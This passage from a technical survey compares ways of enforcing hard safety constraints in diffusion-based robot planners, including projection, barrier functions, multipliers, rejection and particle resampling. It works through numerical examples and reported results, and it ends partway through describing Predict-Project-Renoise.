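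On the two maps with new obstacles, projection at every step gave a collision-free path in 100 percent of attempts, even though the safe set was not convex. However, Christopher and colleagues reported only success and path length for this test, and a path trapped along an obstacle's edge counts as a success. The paths were about as long as the unconstrained planner's. Each path took 383 seconds to generate, compared with 0.56 seconds without constraints and 106 seconds with a solver only at the end. The team had not optimised the code, and the solver ran on two processor cores.

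### Projection on a schedule

Projecting less often would reduce this computation. In *Enforcing Constraints in Generative Sampling via Adaptive Correction Scheduling*, Trupin and Xue (2026) treat the number of projections as limited. They argue that a late projection can make a sample feasible but can't undo the steps computed from infeasible positions. Most of the resulting error tends to come from a few steps that go far outside the safe set, so the sampler should project at those steps.

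After each update, their scheduler measures the distance from the proposed sample to the safe set, called the defect, and projects if the defect exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how many projections and steps remain. With 10 projections and 40 steps left, the scheduler projects if the defect would rank among the largest quarter of those recorded over the same 40 steps in earlier calibration runs. This keeps it from using up its projections on moderate violations before a large one occurs.

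Trupin and Xue tested the adaptive scheduler inside Projected Diffusion Models without changing the network or the projection. They measured how much each schedule reduced error along the sampling path compared with a single projection at the end. With a quarter of the projections, the adaptive schedule achieved 71.2 percent of the reduction from projecting at every step, while even spacing achieved 51.4 percent.

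In six synthetic tests with rotations, rigid motions and uneven terrain, the adaptive schedule reduced the path error by 28 to 69 percent compared with even spacing. The final samples did not always improve. In one rigid-motion test, their distance from the fully projected sampler's samples was 0.201 with the adaptive schedule and 0.169 with even spacing.

The benchmark in these comparisons is the sampler that projects at every step, so a method that matched it perfectly would also reproduce its local traps. The computation saved also depends on how quickly a violation can be measured. A simple formula gives the depth of a path inside a round obstacle, but where no such formula exists, Trupin and Xue use the distance between the sample and its projection, which requires computing the projection that the schedule was meant to avoid.

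### Multipliers instead of projections

Optimisers often handle a constraint by putting a price on violating it and raising the price until the violation stops. This price is called a Lagrange multiplier. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea to diffusion planning. Let g(τ) be a function that is positive when a plan violates the constraint. Their primal-dual method updates the plan and the multiplier λ together:

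τⁱ⁻¹ = τⁱ + (βᵢ/2) (s(τⁱ, i) − λᵢ ∇g(τⁱ)) + √βᵢ z

λᵢ₋₁ = max(0, λᵢ + η g(τⁱ))

The first line resembles guidance with a fixed, user-chosen scale, except that here the scale rises while the sample violates the constraint and falls once the sample is safe, at a rate set by η. A second version, the augmented Lagrangian method, adds a squared penalty whose weight grows at every step. Both versions need only the gradient of g, so they avoid solving an optimisation problem at each step.

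The underlying problem is to find the distribution closest to p for which the average of g is at most zero. This is weaker than a hard constraint, because plans far inside the safe set can compensate for plans that collide. If g(x) = 0.5 − x for the wide obstacle, a plan at 1 has g = −0.5 and a plan at −1 has g = 1.5, so three safe plans at 1 offset one collision at −1. The closest distribution to p that meets the average constraint has about 26 percent of its plans inside the obstacle.

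Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that replacing g with max(g, 0) closes this gap, since the average of max(g, 0) is zero only if violations have zero probability. But for any fixed multiplier λ, the target is the same softened distribution as in guidance with max(g, 0) as the cost, so λ would have to grow without limit to remove every unsafe plan. The convergence theorem for the primal-dual method shows only that it reaches a locally optimal distribution after infinitely many steps, and the researchers state that their approach does not guarantee that every sample is safe.

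The experiments compared the methods on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the snake-like Swimmer, with a limit on the angular velocity of one joint. The planner generated states, and a separate network computed the action to move the robot from each state to the next. The constraint also restricted how quickly successive states could approach the limit. The table gives total violations over 1,000 steps.

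| | Diffuser, no constraint | Projection | Primal-dual | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, violation in plans | 2.55 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Hopper, violation in rollouts | 2.61 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Swimmer, violation in plans | 8.38 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Swimmer, violation in rollouts | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Hopper, seconds per denoising step | 0.0026 | 0.9305 | 0.0027 | 0.0031 |

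Projection was the only one of the three constraint methods that removed every violation from the plans, but it was more than 300 times slower per step than the primal-dual method, and rollouts of its plans still violated the constraints. For Swimmer, the multiplier methods produced slightly unsafe plans but much safer rollouts than projection did. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier methods' plans staying closer to the demonstrations, where the network that chooses actions is more accurate. For Hopper, however, projection gave the smallest total violation in the rollouts as well as in the plans.

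### Constraining only the finished plan

Giaretta and colleagues object to projecting intermediate samples. The robot executes only the finished plan, so only that plan has to be feasible, and forcing noisy samples into the safe set can distort the denoising process without improving safety.

The one-number example supports them. Many samplers shrink the plan as they add noise, and at some point the signal scale α is 0.4 and the noise scale σ is about 0.92. Noisy versions of the safe plan x = 1 are then centred on 0.4, and 54 percent of them fall below 0.5, in the region that the wide obstacle blocks. Projecting at this stage therefore moves more than half of the samples that were heading toward a safe plan.

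Their own method, DiRecT, starts from the control problem behind the exact correction in the previous section, with an optional cost C added. The extra drift u has to minimise

E[w C(τ⁰) + ½ ∫ ‖u‖² dt]

subject to the condition that the finished plan τ⁰ lies in S with probability one. The cost could be path length, for example, and w is its weight. Intermediate samples may lie anywhere.

Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so Giaretta and colleagues make two approximations. The first comes from model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly solves a short-term problem and carries out only the first step. DiRecT plans one denoising step at a time and evaluates the cost and the constraint on the clean estimate. The second approximation multiplies a desired change in the clean estimate by α to get the corresponding change in the noisy sample. This would be exact if the network's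 noise prediction stayed the same after the change.

The algorithm draws τᴺ from a Gaussian and then repeats the following for i = N, …, 1:

1. Compute the length Δtᵢ of the step and the noise coefficient gᵢ from the noise schedule, and draw fresh noise.
2. Take an ordinary denoising step to obtain a proposal τ̄ⁱ⁻¹.
3. Compute the clean estimate τ̃ of this proposal with Tweedie's formula.
4. Find the plan τ* in S that minimises w C(τ*) + αᵢ₋₁² ‖τ* − τ̃‖² / (2gᵢ² Δtᵢ).
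5. Correct the noisy sample: τⁱ⁻¹ = τ̄ⁱ⁻¹ + αᵢ₋₁ (τ* − τ̃).

The algorithm returns τ* from the last pass as the finished plan. If there is no extra cost, line 4 reduces to projecting the clean estimate. The factor αᵢ₋₁ in line 5 is small at high noise, which limits the early corrections.

In this example, the proposal is the noisy sample from the previous section, with α = 0.6, σ = 0.8 and x = 0. Its clean estimate is about −0.80. For the narrow obstacle, line 4 moves the estimate by 0.30 to the edge at −0.5, and line 5 moves the noisy sample by 0.18. The new clean estimate is −0.73, only 0.07 from the old one. For the wide obstacle, the noisy sample moves by 0.78 and the clean estimate reaches −0.35, well short of the edge at 0.5. The approximation in line 5 is therefore poor while both routes remain possible, but later steps can correct the sample again.

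The feasibility proposition assumes that the last subproblem has a feasible solution and that line 4 returns it. That solution is the finished plan, so the plan is safe. None of the approximations can weaken this guarantee, but a single projection at the end provides the same one. If the sample is still near −1 in the last pass, DiRecT returns a point on the narrow obstacle's edge. With a non-convex safe set, the solver may also fail to find a feasible plan. The earlier corrections can bring the sample close to a plausible safe plan before the last projection, but the proposition does not cover this benefit. In the two maze tests, 3 of 100 and 6 of 100 samples still failed.

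### Plans that the robot can physically follow

The constraints so far limit where the robot can go or how fast it can move. Bouvier and colleagues instead project plans onto the set of admissible trajectories, meaning those the robot can physically follow. Their method, DDAT, doesn't need the robot's equations of motion but does need a simulator that computes the next state from the current state and an action.

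The states that a robot can reach from its current state in one time step form the reachable set. DDAT approximates this set by simulating every extreme combination of controls and taking the convex hull of the resulting states, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. It replaces the planned next state with the nearest point in this shape and repeats the process from there. The projections must run one after another because each reachable set depends on the state before it. Each additional control also doubles the number of simulations, so a robot with 12 controls needs 2¹², or 4,096, for each set.

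Choosing the nearest state at each moment does not give the nearest trajectory, because small errors accumulate. In one Hopper test, the projected trajectory drifted far from the plan, although a recorded trajectory that the robot could follow lay close to it. Bouvier and colleagues reduced the drift by also penalising distance from a reference trajectory. For robots with more joints, they had the planner predict actions as well as states. A small network then adjusts each predicted action so that the simulated next state comes closer to the planned one. Since the simulator generates every state from an action, the resulting trajectory is always possible in simulation.

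A feasible trajectory can still perform poorly. Hopper's survival rate was 13 percent when it carried out the planner's predicted actions without the network's adjustments, and 72 percent with the adjustments. A planner that used no projection had a survival rate of 50 percent.

The timing of the projections also mattered, and the results support the objection to projecting noisy samples. Hopper's survival rate was 27 percent when projection began at the first denoising step, 65 percent when it was introduced gradually at low noise, and 63 percent when it was applied only after sampling. In a task where a simulated quadcopter had to weave between obstacles, none of its trajectories passed them when projection began at the first step, compared with 81 and 79 percent for the two later schedules.

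Here a single projection at the end did about as well as gradual projection, unlike in the image experiments of Christopher and colleagues. One likely reason is that the unprojected plans already had roughly the right shape and needed only small changes to become physically possible. A plan that runs through a new obstacle may need a different route, which small changes can't produce.

Bouvier and colleagues also tried including the projections in training, hoping the network would learn to account for them. This made training less stable and did not noticeably improve the trajectories, so projecting only at sampling time works just as well.

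A real four-legged robot had to walk 3 metres within a corridor 1 metre wide, following a plan that was not corrected along the way. It succeeded in 23 of 30 trials with DDAT's plans and in 10 of 30 with those of an ordinary diffusion policy. The robot left the corridor 16 times and fell 4 times with the ordinary policy, but left it only 5 times and fell twice with DDAT.

DDAT guarantees that a trajectory is physically possible only if the simulator is perfect, and no real robot has a perfect simulator. In the version that uses convex hulls, the projected state can also be unreachable when a foot strikes the ground, because sudden contact forces can make the true reachable set non-convex. DDAT enforces only the dynamics. A later projection that moves the path around an obstacle could make the motion impossible again, so a planner that must both obey the dynamics and avoid obstacles has to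 project onto the plans that satisfy both constraints at once.

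## Barrier functions inside the sampler

Projection moves an unsafe sample to the edge of the safe set in one jump, whereas a control barrier function constrains the sample's velocity. It limits how fast a sample inside the set may approach the edge, and it requires a sample outside the set to return at or above a minimum speed. Xiao and colleagues applied this idea to denoising in SafeDiffuser.

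### The barrier theorem

Suppose a robot's state x changes over time as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) u

where f(x) is the motion without any control and u is the control, such as a motor command. The safe set contains every state with b(x) ≥ 0. The function b is a control barrier function if, at every state, some available control satisfies

∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x) u) + κ(b(x)) ≥ 0

where κ is the increasing function from Mizuta and Leung's barrier reward and the first term is the rate at which b changes.

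Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, proved that a system that starts in the safe set and always obeys this condition stays there, a property called forward invariance. At the edge of the set κ(b) is zero, so b can't fall any further. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, add the requirement, unstated in the earlier paper, that the gradient of b must not vanish at the edge. They also stress that the condition works outside the safe set. There κ(b) is negative, so b has to rise, and a system that noise has pushed out of the set returns towards it.

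Because the condition is linear in u, a controller can find the smallest change to a desired control by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. With one constraint and no limits on u, the solution is a simple formula.

### From planning time to diffusion time

SafeDiffuser applies the theorem to the sampler. The "system" is the array of planned states, and the "control" is the velocity ν at which denoising changes that array. At each step, the network first proposes an ordinary update from τⁱ to τ̄ⁱ⁻¹. The sampler then solves

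minimise ‖ν − (τ̄ⁱ⁻¹ − τⁱ)/Δ‖²

subject to ∇b(sₖⁱ) · νₖ + c (b(sₖⁱ) − δ) ≥ 0 for every moment k

and moves the plan by Δν. Here Δ is the length of the step in diffusion time, c is a positive constant and δ is a small safety margin. The robot's equations of motion don't appear anywhere, and ν may take any value.

Since the initial noise is usually unsafe, the plan has to become safe before the steps run out. Xiao and colleagues call denoising finite-time diffusion invariant if there is a noise level at which all planned states satisfy b ≥ 0 and below which they continue to do so. Their theorem guarantees this if the condition above holds at every step and

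δ ≥ |δ − b(sₖᴺ)| e^(−cN) for every moment k

The proof tracks the shortfall δ − b, which shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). After N units of diffusion time, the shortfall is at most δ, so b is at least zero. The proof needs the positive margin δ because without it, the bound would guarantee only that b approaches zero, not that b reaches it in finite time. The 2023 preprint by Xiao and colleagues had no margin and claimed invariance only "with almost probability 1".

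The theorem assumes that b is differentiable, that the quadratic program has a solution at every step, and that denoising is continuous in time, whereas real samplers take finite steps. In the maze experiments, c was 1. In the theorem, the 256 steps span 256 units of time, so each step has length one. With these values, the condition requires the linear approximation of b to be at least δ at the new point. The method is then close to projecting at every step, as described in the previous section.

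The approximation can be poor deep inside an obstacle. In the one-number example, a suitable function for the narrow obstacle is b(x) = (x + 1)² − 0.25. At x = −0.99, close to the centre, its gradient is only 0.02. With δ = 0.01, the condition requires a velocity of 13, so one step of length one moves the sample to about 12, which is safe but absurd as a plan. Shorter steps avoid the overshoot because the gradient grows as the sample moves away from the centre. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) analyses finite steps and finds an error proportional to the square of the step length, which a sufficient margin can offset.

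### A trap, and two ways to loosen the constraint

The robust variant of SafeDiffuser enforces the condition from the first denoising step. On the narrow obstacle, this creates the same local trap as projecting at every step does. At the right-hand edge, the network keeps outputting a move to the left, towards the blocked route, and the quadratic program keeps cancelling it. The sample stays at x = −0.49, where b equals the margin of 0.01.

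Xiao and colleagues designed two other variants to reduce trapping. The relaxed variant subtracts w(i) r from the left-hand side of the condition, where the program chooses r and its objective includes a penalty of r². In the maze, the weight w was 100 until the last ten steps, when it was zero. While w is large, a violation adds very little penalty, so the constraint has almost no effect until those last steps.

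The time-varying variant replaces b ≥ 0 with b ≥ m(i), where m starts low enough for the initial noise to count as safe and rises to zero. Since the sample begins inside this loosened set, ordinary forward invariance is enough for the proof. In the maze, the obstacle grew from almost nothing to almost full size, mostly during the last ten steps. The schedule ended at 0.993 of the required value, so it did not quite meet the theorem's condition. This may be why other researchers found a slight violation of 0.003 in a later rerun.

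Neither variant helps with the narrow obstacle, because nine in ten samples have settled near −1 by the last ten steps, and the constraint pushes them to the closest edge when it returns. Loosening the constraint does help with plans that have many points. Early noise scatters these points across the map, and under the robust variant a point on the wrong side of an obstacle can't pass through it to rejoin its neighbours. With a loosened constraint, the points can form a path before the constraint returns.

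Xiao and colleagues recommend the robust variant when every obstacle is convex and overlapping obstacles form a convex shape, arguing that no traps then exist. But the narrow obstacle is an interval, which is convex, and it still creates a trap. Whether a trap exists depends on whether the planner's preferred route lies inside the obstacle.

### SafeDiffuser in the maze

The researchers placed two obstacles in a maze, an ellipse and a more box-like superellipse. The training paths had been made without regard to them. They ran each method 100 times. The constraint value is zero at an obstacle's edge and −1 at its centre, and the score measures how well the robot reached and stayed near its goal.

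| | Diffuser | Robust | Relaxed | Time-varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum constraint value, ellipse | −0.983 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Mean score | 1.598 | 1.519 | 1.557 | 1.543 |
| Runs with a trapped point | not reported | 100% | 46% | 47% |
| Runs with two or more trapped points | not reported | 100% | 17% | 21% |
| Seconds per step, quadratic program | 0.006 (no program) | 0.106 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
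| Seconds per step, closed form | – | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Diffuser's worst path ran almost through the centre of the ellipse. All three variants avoided both obstacles, and their loss in score was small compared with the spread between runs. Guidance did badly on both obstacle avoidance and score, with a minimum of −0.789 for the ellipse and a mean score of 0.384.

Generating one plan over 256 steps takes about 27 seconds with the quadratic program and less than 2 seconds with the closed form. The closed form handles only the two most threatening constraints at each moment. Two are enough for this maze, but with more obstacles a step may omit a violated constraint. Xiao and colleagues also found that enforcing the constraint in a single step could leave violations, while three steps were enough to make the plan safe.

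For two simulated walking robots under a low roof, the robust variant removed the violations with little loss in score. With joint limits on a robot arm, the mean reward rose from 0.650 to 0.925, perhaps because the limits also prevented collisions.

### SafeFlowMatcher: predict first, then correct

Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, share Giaretta and colleagues' objection to constraining noisy samples, which the robot never executes. Their method has two phases. In the prediction phase, a flow-matching model generates a complete plan without constraints, often in a single step. In the correction phase, time restarts at t = 0 and the plan moves as

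dτ/dt = a (1 − t) v(τ, t) + Δu

where v is the learned velocity and a is a constant, set to 2 in the maze. The first term equals a times the difference between the clean estimate and the current plan, so it pulls the plan towards what the model considers likely. The second is the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition

∇b(sₖ) · uₖ + c sgn(b − δ) |b − δ|^ρ + w r ≥ 0, with 0 < ρ < 1

Here uₖ is the total velocity of planned point k, and w r is a relaxation term that vanishes from time t_w onwards. The power ρ keeps the required speed from fading too quickly near the edge, so a point reaches b = δ in finite time instead of merely approaching it. The theorem states that all points then remain in the set b ≥ δ, and an accompanying proposition bounds the time at which a point arrives:

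T ≤ t_w + (δ − b)^(1−ρ) / (c(1 − ρ))

where b is the point's value at t_w. For this to certify the finished plan, T must be at most 1, when the correction ends. The reported maze settings are c = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01. For a point at an obstacle's centre, the fraction alone comes to about 20. Unless the code measures time differently, the safety in the maze is therefore an experimental result that the proposition does not explain.

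The experiments give good evidence for separating the two phases. The four methods below used the same trained weights, and all had a minimum constraint value of 0.010 over 100 trials.

| | Mean score | Runs with a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint during sampling, no relaxation | 1.138 | 100% |
| Constraint during sampling, relaxed | 1.401 | 12% |
| Prediction then correction, no relaxation | 1.622 | 2% |
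| Prediction then correction, relaxed | 1.632 | 0% |

Yang and colleagues use a stricter test for traps than Xiao and colleagues, because they count any large jump between neighbouring points, even away from an obstacle's edge. With four correction steps, Yang and colleagues' method produced a safe plan in 0.023 seconds, compared with 1.208 seconds for the closed-form version of SafeDiffuser. Their method is faster because it uses far fewer steps, as the time per step is nearly the same.

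A single prediction step has a drawback when there are several routes, because an exact flow model's first clean estimate from pure noise is the average of all plans, whatever the noise. In the one-number example this average is −0.8, which is inside the narrow obstacle, so the correction pushes every plan to the edge at −0.5 and holds it there. More prediction steps restore the variety, but nine plans in ten still end up at an edge. In the maze, the model is given the start and the goal, which probably leaves fewer routes to average.

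Harder tasks may need a longer prediction phase. For stacking blocks with a robot arm, Yang and colleagues show a plan that failed after one prediction step and 999 correction steps, and one that succeeded after 600 prediction steps and 400 correction steps. Their method's mean score on this task was 0.76, compared with 0.73 when the constraint was applied throughout sampling, but this difference was smaller than the spread between runs. On Hopper, the gain was larger, from 0.675 to 0.917.

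### Safe points and unsafe motion

Ku and Lyu (2026) object in *PC-Diffuser* that invariance over diffusion time certifies only the planned points, not the executed trajectory.

Part of the gap arises because the constraint applies only to the planned points and not to the lines between them. Xiao and colleagues formally define a trap as a planned point at an obstacle's edge that lies more than a set distance from the point before it. The line across such a jump can run through the obstacle, as it can when points are projected separately. The robust variant produced at least one such jump in every maze run. When points are close together, making the obstacle slightly wider in the constraint is enough to keep the line between them out of the real obstacle. For example, if two points lie 0.1 apart on the edge of a round obstacle with radius 0.5, the line between them cuts only 0.0025 into it.

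Widening the obstacle does not help if the robot can't follow the planned points. In Ku and Lyu's driving simulation, the three SafeDiffuser variants still collided in 79 to 89 percent of scenarios chosen because the unmodified planner had crashed in them.

Xiao and colleagues answer that a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions can guarantee safety in continuous planning time. This is correct in principle, since the original theorem covers that case. But the guarantee then comes from the controller, which would provide it for any planner. The invariance theorem for denoising adds no further guarantee for the rollout, although safer plans may let the controller intervene less.

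Unlike SafeDiffuser, the controller also needs a model of the robot and a control that is available and safe. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is heading for a wall 1 metre away, its position is still safe, but braking can't prevent the collision. The barrier function must therefore take speed into account, and the controller must act before the robot reaches such a state.

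Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) warn in *D-SafeMPC* that a poor plan from a diffusion model can stop a predictive controller from finding a safe and feasible solution. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes another problem, in which a robot with a barrier-based controller may come to rest somewhere other than its goal.

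Xiao and colleagues describe no such controller in their experiments. Ravish and colleagues extended SafeDiffuser to several robots in one maze and added a barrier filter at execution time, which they call essential. With four robots under joint control, the average number of violations per run fell from 42.66 to 11.33. Each of these violations breached the constraint, because the filter was meant to keep robots at least 0.11 from the walls and the count included only approaches closer than 0.09, wall crossings and exits from the maze.

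## Rejection and resampling

Rejection draws complete plans from the unmodified planner until one passes a check, whereas guidance, projection and barrier functions alter the sample to make it satisfy the constraint. The check only has to return pass or fail, so it can be a collision test or a full physics simulation, and the sampler needs neither a gradient nor a projection.

### Why rejection is exact

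Each draw produces a given safe plan τ with density p(τ). With probability 1 − Z the draw is unsafe, and the sampler starts again under the same conditions. Adding up the ways of returning τ on the first draw, the second and so on gives

p(τ) · 1[τ ∈ S] · (1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …) = p(τ) · 1[τ ∈ S] / Z

which is the restricted distribution q. The shape of the safe set affects the result only through Z. In the one-number example, rejection therefore works equally well for the narrow and the wide obstacle, and it almost always returns a plan near 1.

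The argument holds only if the checker is exact, and small errors matter more when safe plans are rare. If Z = 0.1 and the checker misses 1 percent of unsafe plans, then 0.9 percent of all draws are unsafe plans that pass and 10 percent are safe plans, so about 8 percent of accepted plans are unsafe.

### The number of draws

Rejection takes 1/Z draws on average, but the number varies widely. All of N draws fail with probability (1 − Z)ᴺ.

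| Acceptance probability Z | Average draws | Draws for a 90% chance of a safe plan | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

In the one-number example Z is 0.1, so there is still about a 10 percent chance that all 22 draws fail. A graphics card can generate many draws in parallel, which reduces the wait but not the total computation.

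A robot can't wait indefinitely, so the sampler needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback for when it reaches that limit, such as braking or carrying out the rest of an earlier plan that is still safe. Repeated failures are weak evidence about whether to continue. After 22 unsafe draws in a row, Z, the probability that a draw is safe, could be zero, in which case more draws won't help, or it could plausibly be as high as 0.13.

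Replanning makes the fallback more important. If a rollout uses 20 plans and each search fails independently with probability 0.1, the robot needs the fallback at least once in 88 percent of rollouts. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' shelf task, a rejection sampler with up to 100 draws still collided in 38.7 percent of rollouts, presumably in part because some searches found no safe plan.

### Selecting the best of N

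Best-of-N sampling also draws complete plans, but it always draws N and returns the one with the highest score. If every plan is unsafe, it returns an unsafe plan. It also changes the distribution when safe plans are available. With the wide obstacle, 100 draws and clearance as the score, about ten draws go right and the sampler returns the one farthest right, at about 1.15 on average. More draws push the result further into the tail of the planner's distribution, whereas rejection keeps returning typical plans from the right-hand route.

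A sampler can combine best-of-N with a hard constraint by discarding the unsafe plans and then choosing the highest-scoring plan that remains. Every plan it returns is safe, but choosing by score still distorts the distribution, and the sampler still needs a fallback if every plan is unsafe.

### Particle methods

Rejection carries every draw through to the end, even if it is heading for an obstacle from early on. Particle methods, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, denoise K samples together and redistribute the computation along the way. At each noise level the sampler does three things:

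1. It moves every sample, or particle, one denoising step.
2. It gives each particle a weight that reflects how promising it is.
3. It draws K particles from the current set with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising particles are copied and others disappear.

Resampling offers no advantage over rejection unless the weights are useful before the last step. Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, note that without such weights the number of particles needed is exponential in the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the planner's distribution. For a hard constraint this divergence is −log Z, and its exponential is 1/Z, the average number of samples rejection needs to find one that satisfies the constraint.

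The ideal weights would use hᵢ(τⁱ), the probability that a noisy sample ends as a safe plan. With the exact hᵢ, a single particle would be enough, because its steps would follow Doob's correction. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler of Wu and colleagues uses an approximation h̃ᵢ, computed from the clean estimate. It proposes each move with a guided step of density r and then gives the particle the weight

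w = [p(τⁱ⁻¹ | τⁱ) / r(τⁱ⁻¹ | τⁱ)] · [h̃ᵢ₋₁(τⁱ⁻¹) / h̃ᵢ(τⁱ)]

The first factor corrects for the guidance by comparing the move's probability under the unmodified planner with its probability under the guided step. The second gives more weight to moves that raise the estimated chance of success. Multiplying the weights along a path cancels the intermediate estimates, leaving only the true condition on the finished plan.

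Wu and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the weighted particles converge to the exact conditional distribution as the number of particles goes to infinity. Errors in the clean estimate slow this convergence but don't change the limit. In their image tests, as few as two particles improved on guidance heuristics.

Wu and colleagues require the approximation to be differentiable and strictly positive, and a yes-or-no test of a hard constraint is neither. The noisy sample at 0 in the earlier example has a clean estimate of −0.80. A yes-or-no test of this estimate gives the sample a weight of zero for both obstacles and deletes it, although 10 percent of the plans it could become are safe. A sampler can avoid this by using a smooth positive ramp at intermediate steps and the exact test only at the end.

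*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) generalises the method as Feynman–Kac steering. The user chooses a function Gᵢ, called a potential, for each noise level. The only requirement is that the product of the potentials along the path equals the desired weight on the finished sample, which is exp(λ r(τ⁰)) for a reward r and the indicator for a hard constraint. The particles can move by ordinary denoising steps, so the method does not need the reward's gradient.

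Resampling can make rare outcomes much more common. In a test meant to support safety research, Singhal and colleagues raised the share of toxic text from a diffusion model from 0.3 to 64.7 percent, using eight particles and no gradient. Eight independent draws at the original rate would include a toxic sample only 2.4 percent of the time, so the reward evidently distinguished promising samples before they were finished. More than a third of the outputs were still not toxic.

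When safe plans are rare and the intermediate weights are uninformative, particle methods fail for the same reason as rejection. Resampling only copies existing particles, so it can't create one that is heading for a safe route. In the one-number example, if the weights are uninformative until the route is settled, all eight particles go left with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. Every final weight is then zero with the wide obstacle, and almost certainly zero with the narrow one.

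Resampling also reduces variety, since many final particles may be copies of a few ancestors. The effective sample size measures this loss as the number of equally weighted, independent samples that would be as informative. *Generative diffusion posterior sampling for informative likelihoods* (2025) proposes a different sequence of intermediate weights that gives a higher effective sample size, particularly when the condition is an outlier under the model. Better weights can reduce the number of particles needed, but it is unlikely that any weights that are quick to compute will work for every model.

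### Exact sampling is intractable in the worst case

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, give the reason. They study a diffusion model that generates vectors of d numbers, of which a user observes m linear combinations with Gaussian noise of standard deviation β. The task is to sample vectors that fit the observations, in proportion to their probability under the model. Rejection does this accurately, but its running time is at most a polynomial in d multiplied by

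(O(1) / (β√δ))ᵐ

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The time is exponential in m because every additional measurement is another condition that a random draw has to meet.

Their main theorem concerns models that are easy to sample without conditions and whose scores a polynomial-size neural network can approximate accurately at every relevant noise level. If one-way functions exist, some of these models have conditional distributions that no polynomial-time algorithm can sample. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on average, and most of modern cryptography relies on them.

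The proof hides a one-way function f in the model's distribution:

1. Choose a random string of bits s and compute f(s), which is easy.
2. Generate a vector whose first part encodes s and whose second part encodes f(s). Unconditional sampling is therefore fast.
3. Observe the second part. A sampler that fits this observation has to produce a matching first part, which reveals an input that f maps to the observed output.

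An accurate conditional sampler would thus invert f. The difficult part of the proof is keeping the scores simple at every noise level. Gupta and colleagues do this by encoding each bit of f(s) in the position of a fine grid of points under a bell curve. Heavy noise blurs the grid and hides the bits, so the score becomes that of a simple distribution. At low noise, the possible vectors are far enough apart for the network to identify the nearest one.

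The theorem is about noisy measurements, but the same construction works for a hard constraint that confines each number in the second part to a short interval. The safe set is then a box, which is convex and easy to project onto. Finding a plausible safe vector is still as hard as inverting f because of the planner's distribution.

These are worst-case results. The theorem rules out a fast sampler that is exact for every model and constraint, and Gupta and colleagues draw the same conclusion for particle methods, which in general need more than polynomially many particles. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary robot tasks are hard, because a planner trained to reach for cups is unlikely to contain a cryptographic function.

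### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Gupta and colleagues also prove a stronger result about rejection. If some one-way function on m bits takes at least 2^(cm) time to invert, for a constant c > 0, then there are models for which every conditional sampler takes time exponential in m. Rejection takes poly(d) · 2^(O(m log log d)) time on these models, so no method can improve on it by much in general.

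In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses contain three variables each, takes time exponential in the number n of variables. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

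time. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only slightly.

The theorem about rejection doesn't assume this hypothesis, but the new algorithms weaken the case for the assumption it does make. To invert f with a 3-SAT solver, one writes the circuit that computes f as a formula with a variable for each input bit and each logic gate. If the number of gates is proportional to m, so is the number of variables, and the solver inverts f in less than exponential time. Functions with circuits of this size can therefore no longer satisfy the assumption.

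This excludes functions in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits. Gupta and colleagues used such functions to argue that their results also apply to shallow networks, so that argument does not hold for the stronger result.

Functions with larger circuits may still satisfy the assumption. For circuits with m log m gates, the exponent in the new algorithms' running time is about m √(log m) log log m, so they are slower than trying all 2ᵐ inputs. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same limit for graph problems whose natural encodings need about n log n variables. The claim that rejection is nearly optimal could therefore still hold, but it needs a one-way function whose circuit is larger than linear size.

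The main theorem is unaffected, because it only requires inversion to take longer than polynomial time. The new algorithms also don't make sampling faster in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that the family of algorithms it studies gains nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

### Predict-Project-Renoise

Practical methods accept some approximation in return for fewer draws. A natural compromise is to keep part of an unsafe plan, add noise to it and let the planner finish it again. *Predict-Project-Renoise* starts from an ideal version of this idea. At a fixed noise level i, it repeats two operations:

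1. From the noisy sample τⁱ, draw a finished plan τ⁰ from all the safe plans that the sample could still become, in proportion to their probability.
2. Add fresh noise to τ⁰ to return to level i.

If τⁱ follows qᵢ, the distribution of noisy safe plans, the first operation produces a plan that follows q, and the second turns that plan back into a sample from qᵢ. Together, the two operations leave qᵢ unchanged, so it is stationary. The paper proves that qᵢ is the only stationary distribution and that repeating the operations converges to it from any starting distribution.

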